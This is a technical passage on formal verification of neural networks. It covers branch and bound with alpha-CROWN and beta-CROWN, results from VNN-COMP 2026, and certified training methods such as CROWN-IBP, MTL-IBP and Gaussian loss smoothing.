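When alpha-CROWN's bound is negative, a verifier can split an unstable neuron into two cases, one where it is on and one where it is off. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. Branch and bound repeats this step until it has settled every case, so a verifier built on alpha-CROWN is complete even though alpha-CROWN alone is not.

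### The loop

Each case consists of the input set and a list of split constraints, which fix certain neurons as on or off. The verifier starts with one case in which no neuron is fixed.

1. Compute a lower bound on F with alpha-CROWN. If it is positive, the specification holds.
2. Otherwise, pick an open case and one of its unstable neurons, with pre-activation z and output h.
3. Split the case in two. Where z ≥ 0, set l = 0 and replace h by z. Where z < 0, set u = 0 and replace h by 0.
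4. Run alpha-CROWN on both new cases.
5. Discard any case whose bound is positive and keep the others open.
6. Return to step 2. Stop when no case is open, which proves the specification, or when the search finds an input with F(x) ≤ 0, which disproves it.

If the lowest bound among the open cases is negative, it is a sound lower bound for the whole problem, so a verifier that runs out of time still has a usable result.

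The max network is small enough to follow the whole search. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1 and let the specification be "y stays below 1.25", so F = 1.25 − y. The true maximum of y is 1, but alpha-CROWN can only show that y ≤ 2, which gives F ≥ −0.75. Splitting the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ gives two cases:

- If it is off, y ≤ ½x₂ + ½ ≤ 1, so F ≥ 0.25 and the case is closed.
- If it is on, y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5, so F ≥ −0.25 and the case stays open.

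In the open case, the verifier next splits the neuron with pre-activation x₂. Whether that neuron is on or off, alpha-CROWN now finds y ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, so F ≥ 0.25 and the proof is complete.

The verifier needed only three cases, although three neurons have eight on/off patterns. It never had to split the neuron with pre-activation −x₂. That neuron's best slope was 0 in the first closed case, ½ in the case that stayed open, and 0 and 1 in the last two. Because the best slope can change with each split, the verifier optimises the slopes again every time.

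### Which neuron to split

Splitting on any neuron is sound, but a poor choice can multiply the number of cases. If the verifier had split first on the neuron whose pre-activation is x₂, alpha-CROWN's bounds for the two cases would have been −0.75 and −0.25, leaving both unresolved.

Computing the new bounds for every candidate would take too long, so verifiers use a score. BaBSR, the branching rule of the LP-based verifier of the same name, estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Much of the gain comes from removing the constant that the neuron's upper line adds. In the max network, this constant is 1 for the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ and ½ for the one with pre-activation x₂, which favours splitting the first neuron, the better choice.

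Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes a few of BaBSR's top candidates, computes actual bounds for the cases each would create, and splits the neuron that gives the largest improvement. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split.

A verifier can also split the input set by halving the range of one coordinate. This works well for the aircraft collision networks, which have five inputs. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split neurons.

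### Bounding many cases at once

The cases share the same weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and split constraints, so a graphics processor can run the backward passes for hundreds of them together. In the alpha-CROWN paper, Xu and colleagues took up to 400 open cases at a time on their smallest network and 200 on the two larger ones, split each in two, and bounded all the new cases as one batch.

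Early in the search there may be only one open case, which would leave most of the processor idle. The verifier can then split several neurons at once, and splitting eight, for example, gives 256 cases.

### Contradictory splits

Alpha-CROWN makes a split neuron linear, but it still minimises the final bound over the whole input set, including inputs that violate the split constraint. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such a method is incomplete, even if it splits every neuron.

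The max network shows why. Suppose a verifier with a poor branching rule reaches the case where the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ is on and the other two are off. Their pre-activations are x₂ and −x₂, which cannot both be negative, so no input belongs to this case. Alpha-CROWN doesn't detect that the case is empty. It sets y = x₁ − x₂ and computes a minimum of −0.75 for F = 1.25 − x₁ + x₂, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. There are no neurons left to split and no slopes left to optimise, so the verifier can neither prove the case nor find a counterexample in it.

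An LP solver handles this case because it keeps the split constraints as inequalities. Here x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 leave only x₂ = 0, where F is at least 0.25.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the procedure becomes complete if an LP checks every contradictory case that has no neurons left to split. LPs are slow, so the verifier uses them only when alpha-CROWN seems stuck, which in the experiments meant having 12,000 open cases. The LPs use the hidden-layer bounds alpha-CROWN has already computed. When an LP settles a case, the verifier tries the parent case next, because settling the parent removes all of its descendants.

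### Alpha-CROWN's solving times

Xu and colleagues tested this verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks called Base, Wide and Deep. The task in each problem is to determine whether a small change to an image can make the network predict one particular wrong class. They sorted the Base problems into easy, medium and hard by how well BaBSR had done on them. Every method ran on one CPU core and one GPU, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

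| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522.5 (0%) | 1,335.4 (0%) | 2,875.2 (35.2%) | 3,325.7 (50.3%) | 2,855.2 (54.0%) |
| GNN-online | 207.4 (0%) | 638.2 (0.4%) | 1,255.4 (15.6%) | 1,642.0 (19.0%) | 1,845.7 (18.4%) |
| BDD+ BaBSR | 15.7 (0%) | 51.9 (0.4%) | 628.0 (13.4%) | 510.6 (11.4%) | 230.1 (4.4%) |
| Alpha-CROWN | 11.9 (0%) | 42.0 (0%) | 633.9 (13.0%) | 375.2 (8.5%) | 81.55 (1.6%) |

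GNN-online bounds each case with an LP and chooses splits with a graph neural network. On the Deep network, alpha-CROWN was about 23 times as fast, even though it used the simpler BaBSR scores to choose splits and needed seven times as many cases. On the Wide network, it needed an average of 53,481 cases, compared with 389 for GNN-online, but it took about 7 milliseconds per case, while GNN-online took more than 4 seconds.

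Part of this advantage comes from hardware, because the LP solvers could not use the graphics processor. BDD+ BaBSR is a fairer comparison because it also runs on a graphics processor and uses BaBSR's scores, but it gets its bounds from a different optimisation method, Lagrangian decomposition. Alpha-CROWN was nearly three times as fast as BDD+ BaBSR on the Deep network and slightly slower on the hard Base problems.

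### Beta-CROWN

Beta-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the split constraints into the backward pass, so the verifier no longer needs LPs. Suppose a case assumes that a neuron with pre-activation z is on. Then z ≥ 0 for every input in the case, and for any multiplier β ≥ 0,

F(x) − βz ≤ F(x).

Any lower bound on F − βz over the whole input set is therefore a lower bound on F within the case. If the case assumes the neuron is off, z is negative and the verifier bounds F + βz instead. INVPROP treats output constraints the same way, with its multiplier γ.

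For example, let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and suppose we want the minimum of 2x₁ − x₂ in the case where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring the constraint gives −3, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, which is not in the case. With the multiplier, the expression becomes

2x₁ − x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂) = (2 − β)x₁ − (1 − β)x₂,

and its minimum over the box is −|2 − β| − |1 − β|. This is −3 for β = 0 and −1 for β = 1. The second value is exact, because 2x₁ − x₂ really is −1 at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where the constraint holds. Making β much larger doesn't help. At β = 3 the bound is back to −3.

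Only one step of the backward pass changes. After going from h to z, the verifier subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the neuron is on and adds β if it is off. It then continues through the affine map. If every β is 0, the result is alpha-CROWN's bound.

The verifier optimises the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent, setting any negative β to 0 after each step. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop early. For fixed l and u, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the LP with split constraints. The method can also optimise the hidden bounds, with separate multipliers for each layer.

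Once every unstable neuron is fixed, the LP is exact, so branch and bound with beta-CROWN is complete. In the contradictory case of the max network, a multiplier of 1 on the neuron with pre-activation −x₂ is enough:

F + (−x₂) = 1.25 − x₁ + x₂ − x₂ = 1.25 − x₁ ≥ 0.25.

When no input satisfies the constraints, the bound can grow without limit. For example, the constraints x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 contradict each other. Subtracting β times the left side of each from F adds 0.5β to the bound, so a large enough β makes the bound positive.

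### What beta-CROWN achieved

Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN on 100 problems for each of the same three networks, again with a one-hour limit. The table gives average times and timeouts. The figures for the two older methods come from their developers, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, with LPs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
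| Alpha-CROWN, occasional LPs | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR scores | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| Beta-CROWN, FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On the Deep network, beta-CROWN with BaBSR scores needed 205 cases on average, against 2,455 for alpha-CROWN, which suggests that the multipliers made each bound much tighter. On the Base network, beta-CROWN with the same scores went through four times as many cases as alpha-CROWN in a third of the time, which tighter bounds can't explain. Avoiding the LPs probably helped, but the paper does not separate this from other differences between the two programs. Switching from BaBSR scores to FSB cut the number of cases on this network from about 510,000 to 208,000 and roughly halved the time.

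Beta-CROWN also does well when the search stops early. On CNN-A-Adv, the MNIST network where joint optimisation and the best of the three LPs both verified 14% of the images, it verified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be verified. The multi-neuron verifier PRIMA reached 44.5% in 136 seconds. A larger gap remained on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, where beta-CROWN verified 46.5% against an upper limit of 65%.

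### Cutting planes and smooth activations

The current alpha-beta-CROWN verifier combines these methods with several later ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

GCP-CROWN and BICCOS add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every actual input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. A cutting plane can involve several neurons, so it can give tighter bounds than relaxing each neuron separately. Like split constraints, cutting planes can enter the backward pass with non-negative multipliers.

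BICCOS infers its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. In the max network, let δ₁ and δ₂ indicate whether the neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ are on (1) or off (0). The verifier ruled out counterexamples with both neurons on, so any counterexample must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. In a larger network, an inequality like this can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search.

GenBaB (Shi et al., 2024) extends branch and bound to nonlinear functions other than ReLU. A sigmoid has no on and off states, so the verifier divides its pre-activation range into smaller intervals and draws new bounding lines on each. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but a sigmoid stays curved on every piece, so further splits shrink the gap between the lines without ever closing it. Halving an already narrow interval typically cuts the gap to about a quarter.

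Alpha-beta-CROWN also includes two techniques described earlier, mixed-integer programming for small networks and, since 2025, clipping.

### VNN-COMP 2026

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 problems. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

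A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Speed matters only for meeting the time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which usually can total at most six hours.

| Tool | Regular score | Regular problems solved | Extended score |
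|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 600.0 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 574.0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 478.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | – |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 271.3 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 158.0 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – |

The two leading tools both optimise the slopes of ReLU relaxations and run branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck also uses zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Bright implements DeepPoly, alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN bounds. It came seventh mainly because it entered only 11 benchmarks, on which it averaged 91 points.

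PyRAT and CORA rely on zonotopes, and NNV mostly on star sets. NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with clause learning, a technique from Boolean satisfiability solvers that records why a combination of splits failed. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two benchmarks because of penalties for wrong answers, and would have finished third without those penalties.

The scores are harder to interpret because the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and because participants may tune their tools for each benchmark. One result also looks doubtful. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's creators had removed problems on which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would be unlikely to be penalized. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its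 perfect score may be genuine, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

The entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and gives up if neither bound is good enough. It reported 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN. On a malware classification benchmark it proved 120 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 121, so splitting was hardly needed. On the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks it proved none, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127 and 139. Those two benchmarks exaggerate the difference, because their creators had filtered out images that plain CROWN could verify. The comparison is also uneven because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

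### How large a network?

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved every problem on 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The table, from Ladner and colleagues, shows how its results varied with network type and size. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Network type | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
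| ImageNet, VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generation | convolutional, transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Tiny ImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | binarised | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
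| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN handled VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, without difficulty, while transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters were among the hardest. Difficulty also depends on the input set. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, and the image generators have only five inputs.

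Transformers multiply computed values together and use the softmax function, so their relaxations accumulate errors from several kinds of nonlinearity. The benchmark's transformers were already simplified to make verification easier, with only two or three layers and three attention heads each. They also used batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map once training ends, instead of layer normalisation. The perturbation was 1/255 per pixel and the time limit was 100 seconds.

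The traffic sign networks use the sign function, which jumps between −1 and 1. The tools solved 36 problems on this benchmark, all by finding counterexamples rather than by proving the property.

The lowest success rates for convolutional networks came from a benchmark of 60 problems on networks trained to be verifiable. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 problems, Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20. But the benchmark's creator had chosen the problems by running alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties and taking many of the slowest. Only 5% of the full set had timed out at a limit of 1,000 seconds, although 14% had for one of the six networks.

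### The trend

Alpha-beta-CROWN also won in 2021 and 2025, but its lead has narrowed. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it finished 137 or 240 points ahead of NeuralSAT, out of a possible 1,600, depending on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. In 2026 its lead over Vibecheck was 65 points out of 2,400.

Tools can now handle a wider range of networks. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. Seven of the eight additions, including VGG-16, the vision transformers and an object detector, had been in the extended track in 2025, and at least half of the participants now wanted them to count.

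Progress is easiest to see on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have been a standard test since Reluplex. In 2017, some queries took days or did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and alpha-beta-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

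## Use in training networks that can be verified

A verifier's success depends heavily on the network's training. Developers can therefore change the network so that existing bounds work well on it, instead of tightening the bounds. Certified training does this by computing worst-case bounds during training and adjusting the weights to improve those bounds.

### Putting a bound into the loss

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a network does on its training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. Let m_i be the margin over wrong class i, meaning the correct class's output minus the output for class i. The loss on one example is then

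ln(1 + the sum of e^(−m_i) over all wrong classes),

which falls whenever a margin rises.

Training for robustness means minimising the loss at the worst input in the set. Computing that worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods use an estimate from one side or the other:

- Adversarial training runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on the input it finds. The loss at that input is never higher than the worst-case loss.
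- Certified training puts a lower bound on each margin into the formula. The result is never lower than the worst-case loss.

Suppose there are three classes, and the margins at the original image are 4 and 3. The ordinary loss is 0.07. If a bounding method guarantees only that the margins are at least 2 and −1 over the whole input set, the certified loss is 1.35. This may be higher than the true worst-case loss even if both bounds are exact, because the two margins may reach their minima at different inputs.

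Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained an MNIST network this way for ε = 0.1. It classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under attack, but their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images.

Certified training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, through every step of the bound calculation. Alpha-CROWN also differentiates through the bound, but it adjusts the slopes and keeps the weights fixed.

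A network with no hidden layer shows what these gradients do. Its margin is w · x + b, and the minimum over an l-infinity ball around x₀ is

w · x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁.

The derivative of the margin with respect to one weight is that weight's input value, minus ε if the weight is positive or plus ε if it is negative. If the input value is smaller than ε in absolute value, raising the margin always moves the weight toward zero. An attacker could flip the sign of such an input, so the classifier is safer without it.

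### CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP in 2018. Its bounds are so loose early in training that using them alone often makes training diverge. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero and minimised

κ × the ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × the certified loss,

lowering κ as training went on.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced CROWN-IBP, which adds a single backward bound pass. Each training step works as follows:

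1. Run IBP forward through the network to get l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. Use these values to choose CROWN's two lines for each unstable neuron.
3. Run one backward bound pass from the margins to the input and concretise the result.
4. Combine the two lower bounds on each margin as (1 − β) × the IBP bound + β × the CROWN bound.
5. Put the combined bounds into the certified loss, mix it with the ordinary loss using κ, and update the weights.

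Any β between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, because both bounds are valid. β starts at 1 and falls to 0, so training begins with the tighter bound and ends with IBP alone.

In the earlier two-layer example with z = 2 max(0, x) − x, the output is always 0. The single backward pass raises the lower bound from IBP's −7 to −1.71, compared with −1 for DeepPoly.

CROWN-IBP skips DeepPoly's backward passes from the hidden neurons, so its computation grows only linearly with the network's depth, as Balauca and colleagues note. In the earlier six-layer example, the full set of passes took as much work as about 1,500 forward passes. That is practical for a verifier, which runs the set once per image, but training would have to run it for every image in every epoch (one pass through the training data). With MNIST's 60,000 training images, 100 epochs would require six million sets. The program must also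 keep the intermediate matrices in memory to compute gradients.

Alpha-CROWN would multiply this work by the number of slope updates. It would also have to keep searching for new slopes, because the best slopes change with the weights.

Zhang and colleagues report that training with linear relaxations can be hundreds of times slower than ordinary training. On a small MNIST network, an earlier linear-relaxation method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory, even with random projections to speed it up.

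CROWN-IBP's backward pass needs one row for each wrong class, so it takes a lot of computation on a dataset like Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Xu and colleagues solved this with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's output. The backward pass then has only one quantity to bound.

CROWN-IBP improved on the best earlier IBP results. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it reduced the verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy, from 8.55% to 7.02%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it reduced the verified error from 55.88% to 46.03%.

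Ending with IBP makes sense because IBP training produces networks that IBP can verify well. Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network with IBP and checked it at ε = 0.3. IBP gave a verified error of 10.68% and CROWN gave 65.26%, although CROWN is usually much tighter on normally trained networks. CROWN's lower line can allow negative outputs from a ReLU, which IBP never does.

### The paradox of certified training

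*On the Paradox of Certified Training* tested whether tighter bounds train better networks. It trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and measured its certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. To measure tightness, it certified a normally trained network with each relaxation at increasing radii and computed the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for tighter relaxations.

| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
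|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β kept at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

HBox treats affine layers exactly, as DeepPoly does, but bounds an unstable ReLU's output by the constants 0 and u.

Training with the loosest relaxation produced the best network, and training with the two tightest produced the worst. hBox is never looser than IBP, so with the best possible weights for IBP, hBox would certify at least as many images as IBP does. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox, so the three-point drop from IBP to hBox must come from gradient descent finding worse weights. This argument does not cover DeepPoly, which is looser than IBP on some networks.

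The paper identifies two properties that make a relaxation hard to optimise. One is discontinuity, such as the jump that DeepPoly's area rule causes at w = 0 in the earlier one-neuron example, y = max(0, x + w) + 1. Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0.5 and minimises the lower bound. It moves w toward zero, steps over the jump, and lands where the bound is 1 and the gradient is zero, which gives no direction for getting back.

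HBox and CROWN-IBP with β = 1 also have jumps. DeepZ does not, because its slope u/(u − l) changes continuously, but it still gave the lowest certified accuracy.

The paper attributes this to the other property, sensitivity. When a relaxation is sensitive, its loss depends on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, so the gradient reliably predicts how the loss will change only for very small steps. DeepZ's slope is one bound divided by the difference between the two bounds, and in a deep network those bounds depend on similar quotients from earlier layers. IBP needs no division and is neither discontinuous nor very sensitive.

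The paper also reports attempts to repair the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse. In the table, for example, replacing DeepPoly's lower line with DeepZ's removes the jumps but leaves certified accuracy about the same.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier suggested that linear relaxations regularise the network too strongly, leaving it with too little capacity. They trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With a linear relaxation, the size of the weights in one layer stayed flat and then began to shrink at around ε = 0.2, while the verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. These observations are compatible with the optimisation explanation, since small weights may be a sign that training has reached a poor solution.

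### Gaussian loss smoothing

If the shape of the loss causes the paradox, smoothing the loss should make tighter relaxations more useful. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at the current weights θ by its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = the average of L(θ + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound at w = 0 is about 0.54, partway between the values on the two sides of the jump. The bound now falls gradually, so the gradient shows where the drop is.

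Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss doesn't grow too fast. They also prove that smoothing makes local optima less sharp. But smoothing only works well for the right σ. On one convolutional network, σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum from the DeepPoly loss. With σ = 0.000001 the minimum remained, and with σ = 0.0005 the loss was almost flat.

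Two methods estimate the average, which has no practical exact formula. PGPE evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights and computes an update direction from those values alone, so the relaxation doesn't have to be differentiable. RGS uses gradients of the relaxation and is up to 40 times faster. The table gives the certified accuracies.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
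| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

Smoothing the loss reverses the order, and DeepPoly does best. IBP gets worse, probably because its loss is already smooth and the sampling only adds noise. This result is stronger evidence for the optimisation explanation than the original comparison, because smoothing changes the shape of the loss while keeping the same relaxation.

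DeepPoly with RGS is only 0.65 percentage points better than ordinary IBP training, and each update needs DeepPoly bounds at several sets of weights. Balauca and colleagues beat the leading methods in many settings when every method trained the same architecture, but full DeepPoly limits how large that architecture can be. Mao and colleagues still describe IBP as the most effective relaxation for training.

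### Training on partial bounds

IBP training lowers ordinary accuracy because making interval bounds tight over the whole input set severely restricts the weights. Several later methods keep IBP but design the loss to cover only part of the worst case. The loss is then no longer a sound bound, but this does not affect the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

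The main methods do this in different ways:

- SABR runs a PGD attack to find a bad input, then applies IBP only to a small box around it, inside the original input box. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it also shrinks the interval after each ReLU.
- TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP for the first part and a PGD attack for the second, so IBP's overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS combines this with SABR's smaller box.
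- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss.

The true worst-case loss always lies between the two losses that MTL-IBP averages, so for any one image, some weight would give exactly that loss. However, the method uses the same weight for all images.

Networks trained this way need a strong verifier. Mao and colleagues used a local linear approximation of each network to compare the width of IBP's bounds with that of optimal bounds. For small ε, IBP's bounds were loosest on the networks with the highest certified accuracy, which IBP helped train but could not certify.

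Training makes networks easier to verify by reducing the number of unstable neurons. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with a leading adversarial method. Researchers therefore usually train with IBP or a partial version of it, then certify the finished network with a complete verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

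CTBench (ICML 2025) compares these methods using the same convolutional architecture, CNN7, and the same complete verifier, MN-BaB. Mao and colleagues tuned each method and corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
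| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Partial bounds help a lot at small radii. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its ordinary accuracy is 11 points higher. At ε = 8/255, its certified accuracy is barely higher, but its ordinary accuracy is still 6 points higher. All the methods are far less accurate than normal training, which reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture.

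Earlier papers had overstated the newer methods' advantage by comparing them with poorly tuned baselines. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, better tuning and implementation alone raised IBP's certified accuracy from 52.85% to 55.99%. The six methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, none of the six networks could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of such images would have been close to zero.

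In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that comparing one network per method is misleading, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark and looked for the best trade-offs. They used only IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds during the search, then certified the best networks with alpha-beta-CROWN.

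At small radii, SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the new settings raised both accuracies for MTL-IBP by about 2 percentage points. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all the methods gave broadly similar results, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

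Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results are too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the trade-offs on the CIFAR-10 test set were always worse.

Their code also produced the six networks in VNN-COMP 2026's certified-training benchmark, all trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report results from running alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, giving the highest certified accuracy a better verifier could reach.

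| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
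| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the verifier is now one of the limits on measured progress. The wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy but might be the more robust, because alpha-beta-CROWN left one in seven images undecided. At ε = 8/255, few images time out, so a better verifier would hardly help. The best certified accuracy at this radius is only about 2.4 percentage points higher than the 33.06% that CROWN-IBP reached in 2019.

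alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 competition problems on these networks, 27 with proofs and 11 with counterexamples. SuperSimple, which stops after alpha-CROWN, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so every proof on this benchmark seems to have needed more than optimised slopes.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing the best trade-offs. They recommend designing training methods for fast verification instead of relying on longer time limits.

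### Power-flow networks

Certified training can also cover a whole operating range instead of small regions around training examples. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use it for networks that help run electricity grids. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping voltages, line currents and generator outputs within limits. A neural network can approximate the solution thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but its answer may break some of these limits.

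Giraud and colleagues train one kind of network to predict the voltage at every bus (connection point) in the grid. Explicit formulas then give the currents and power flows, so bounds can pass through the network and the formulas together. The training loss includes the average of CROWN's upper bounds on how far each quantity can exceed its limits when loads are between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

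The training method uses CROWN with fixed slopes because optimising the slopes would add another loop to each training step. The input range stays the same throughout training, so the method doesn't need separate bounds for every training example, which is probably why the extra work is modest. For the largest grid, with 793 buses, training time rose from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

The formulas need relaxations of their own. Power is a product of voltage and current, which the program bounds with the same four inequalities that auto_LiRPA uses for multiplication. The size of a voltage with components a and b is √(a² + b²), and a safe upper bound is

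max(|a|, |b|) + (√2 − 1) min(|a|, |b|),

which is at most about 8% too high.

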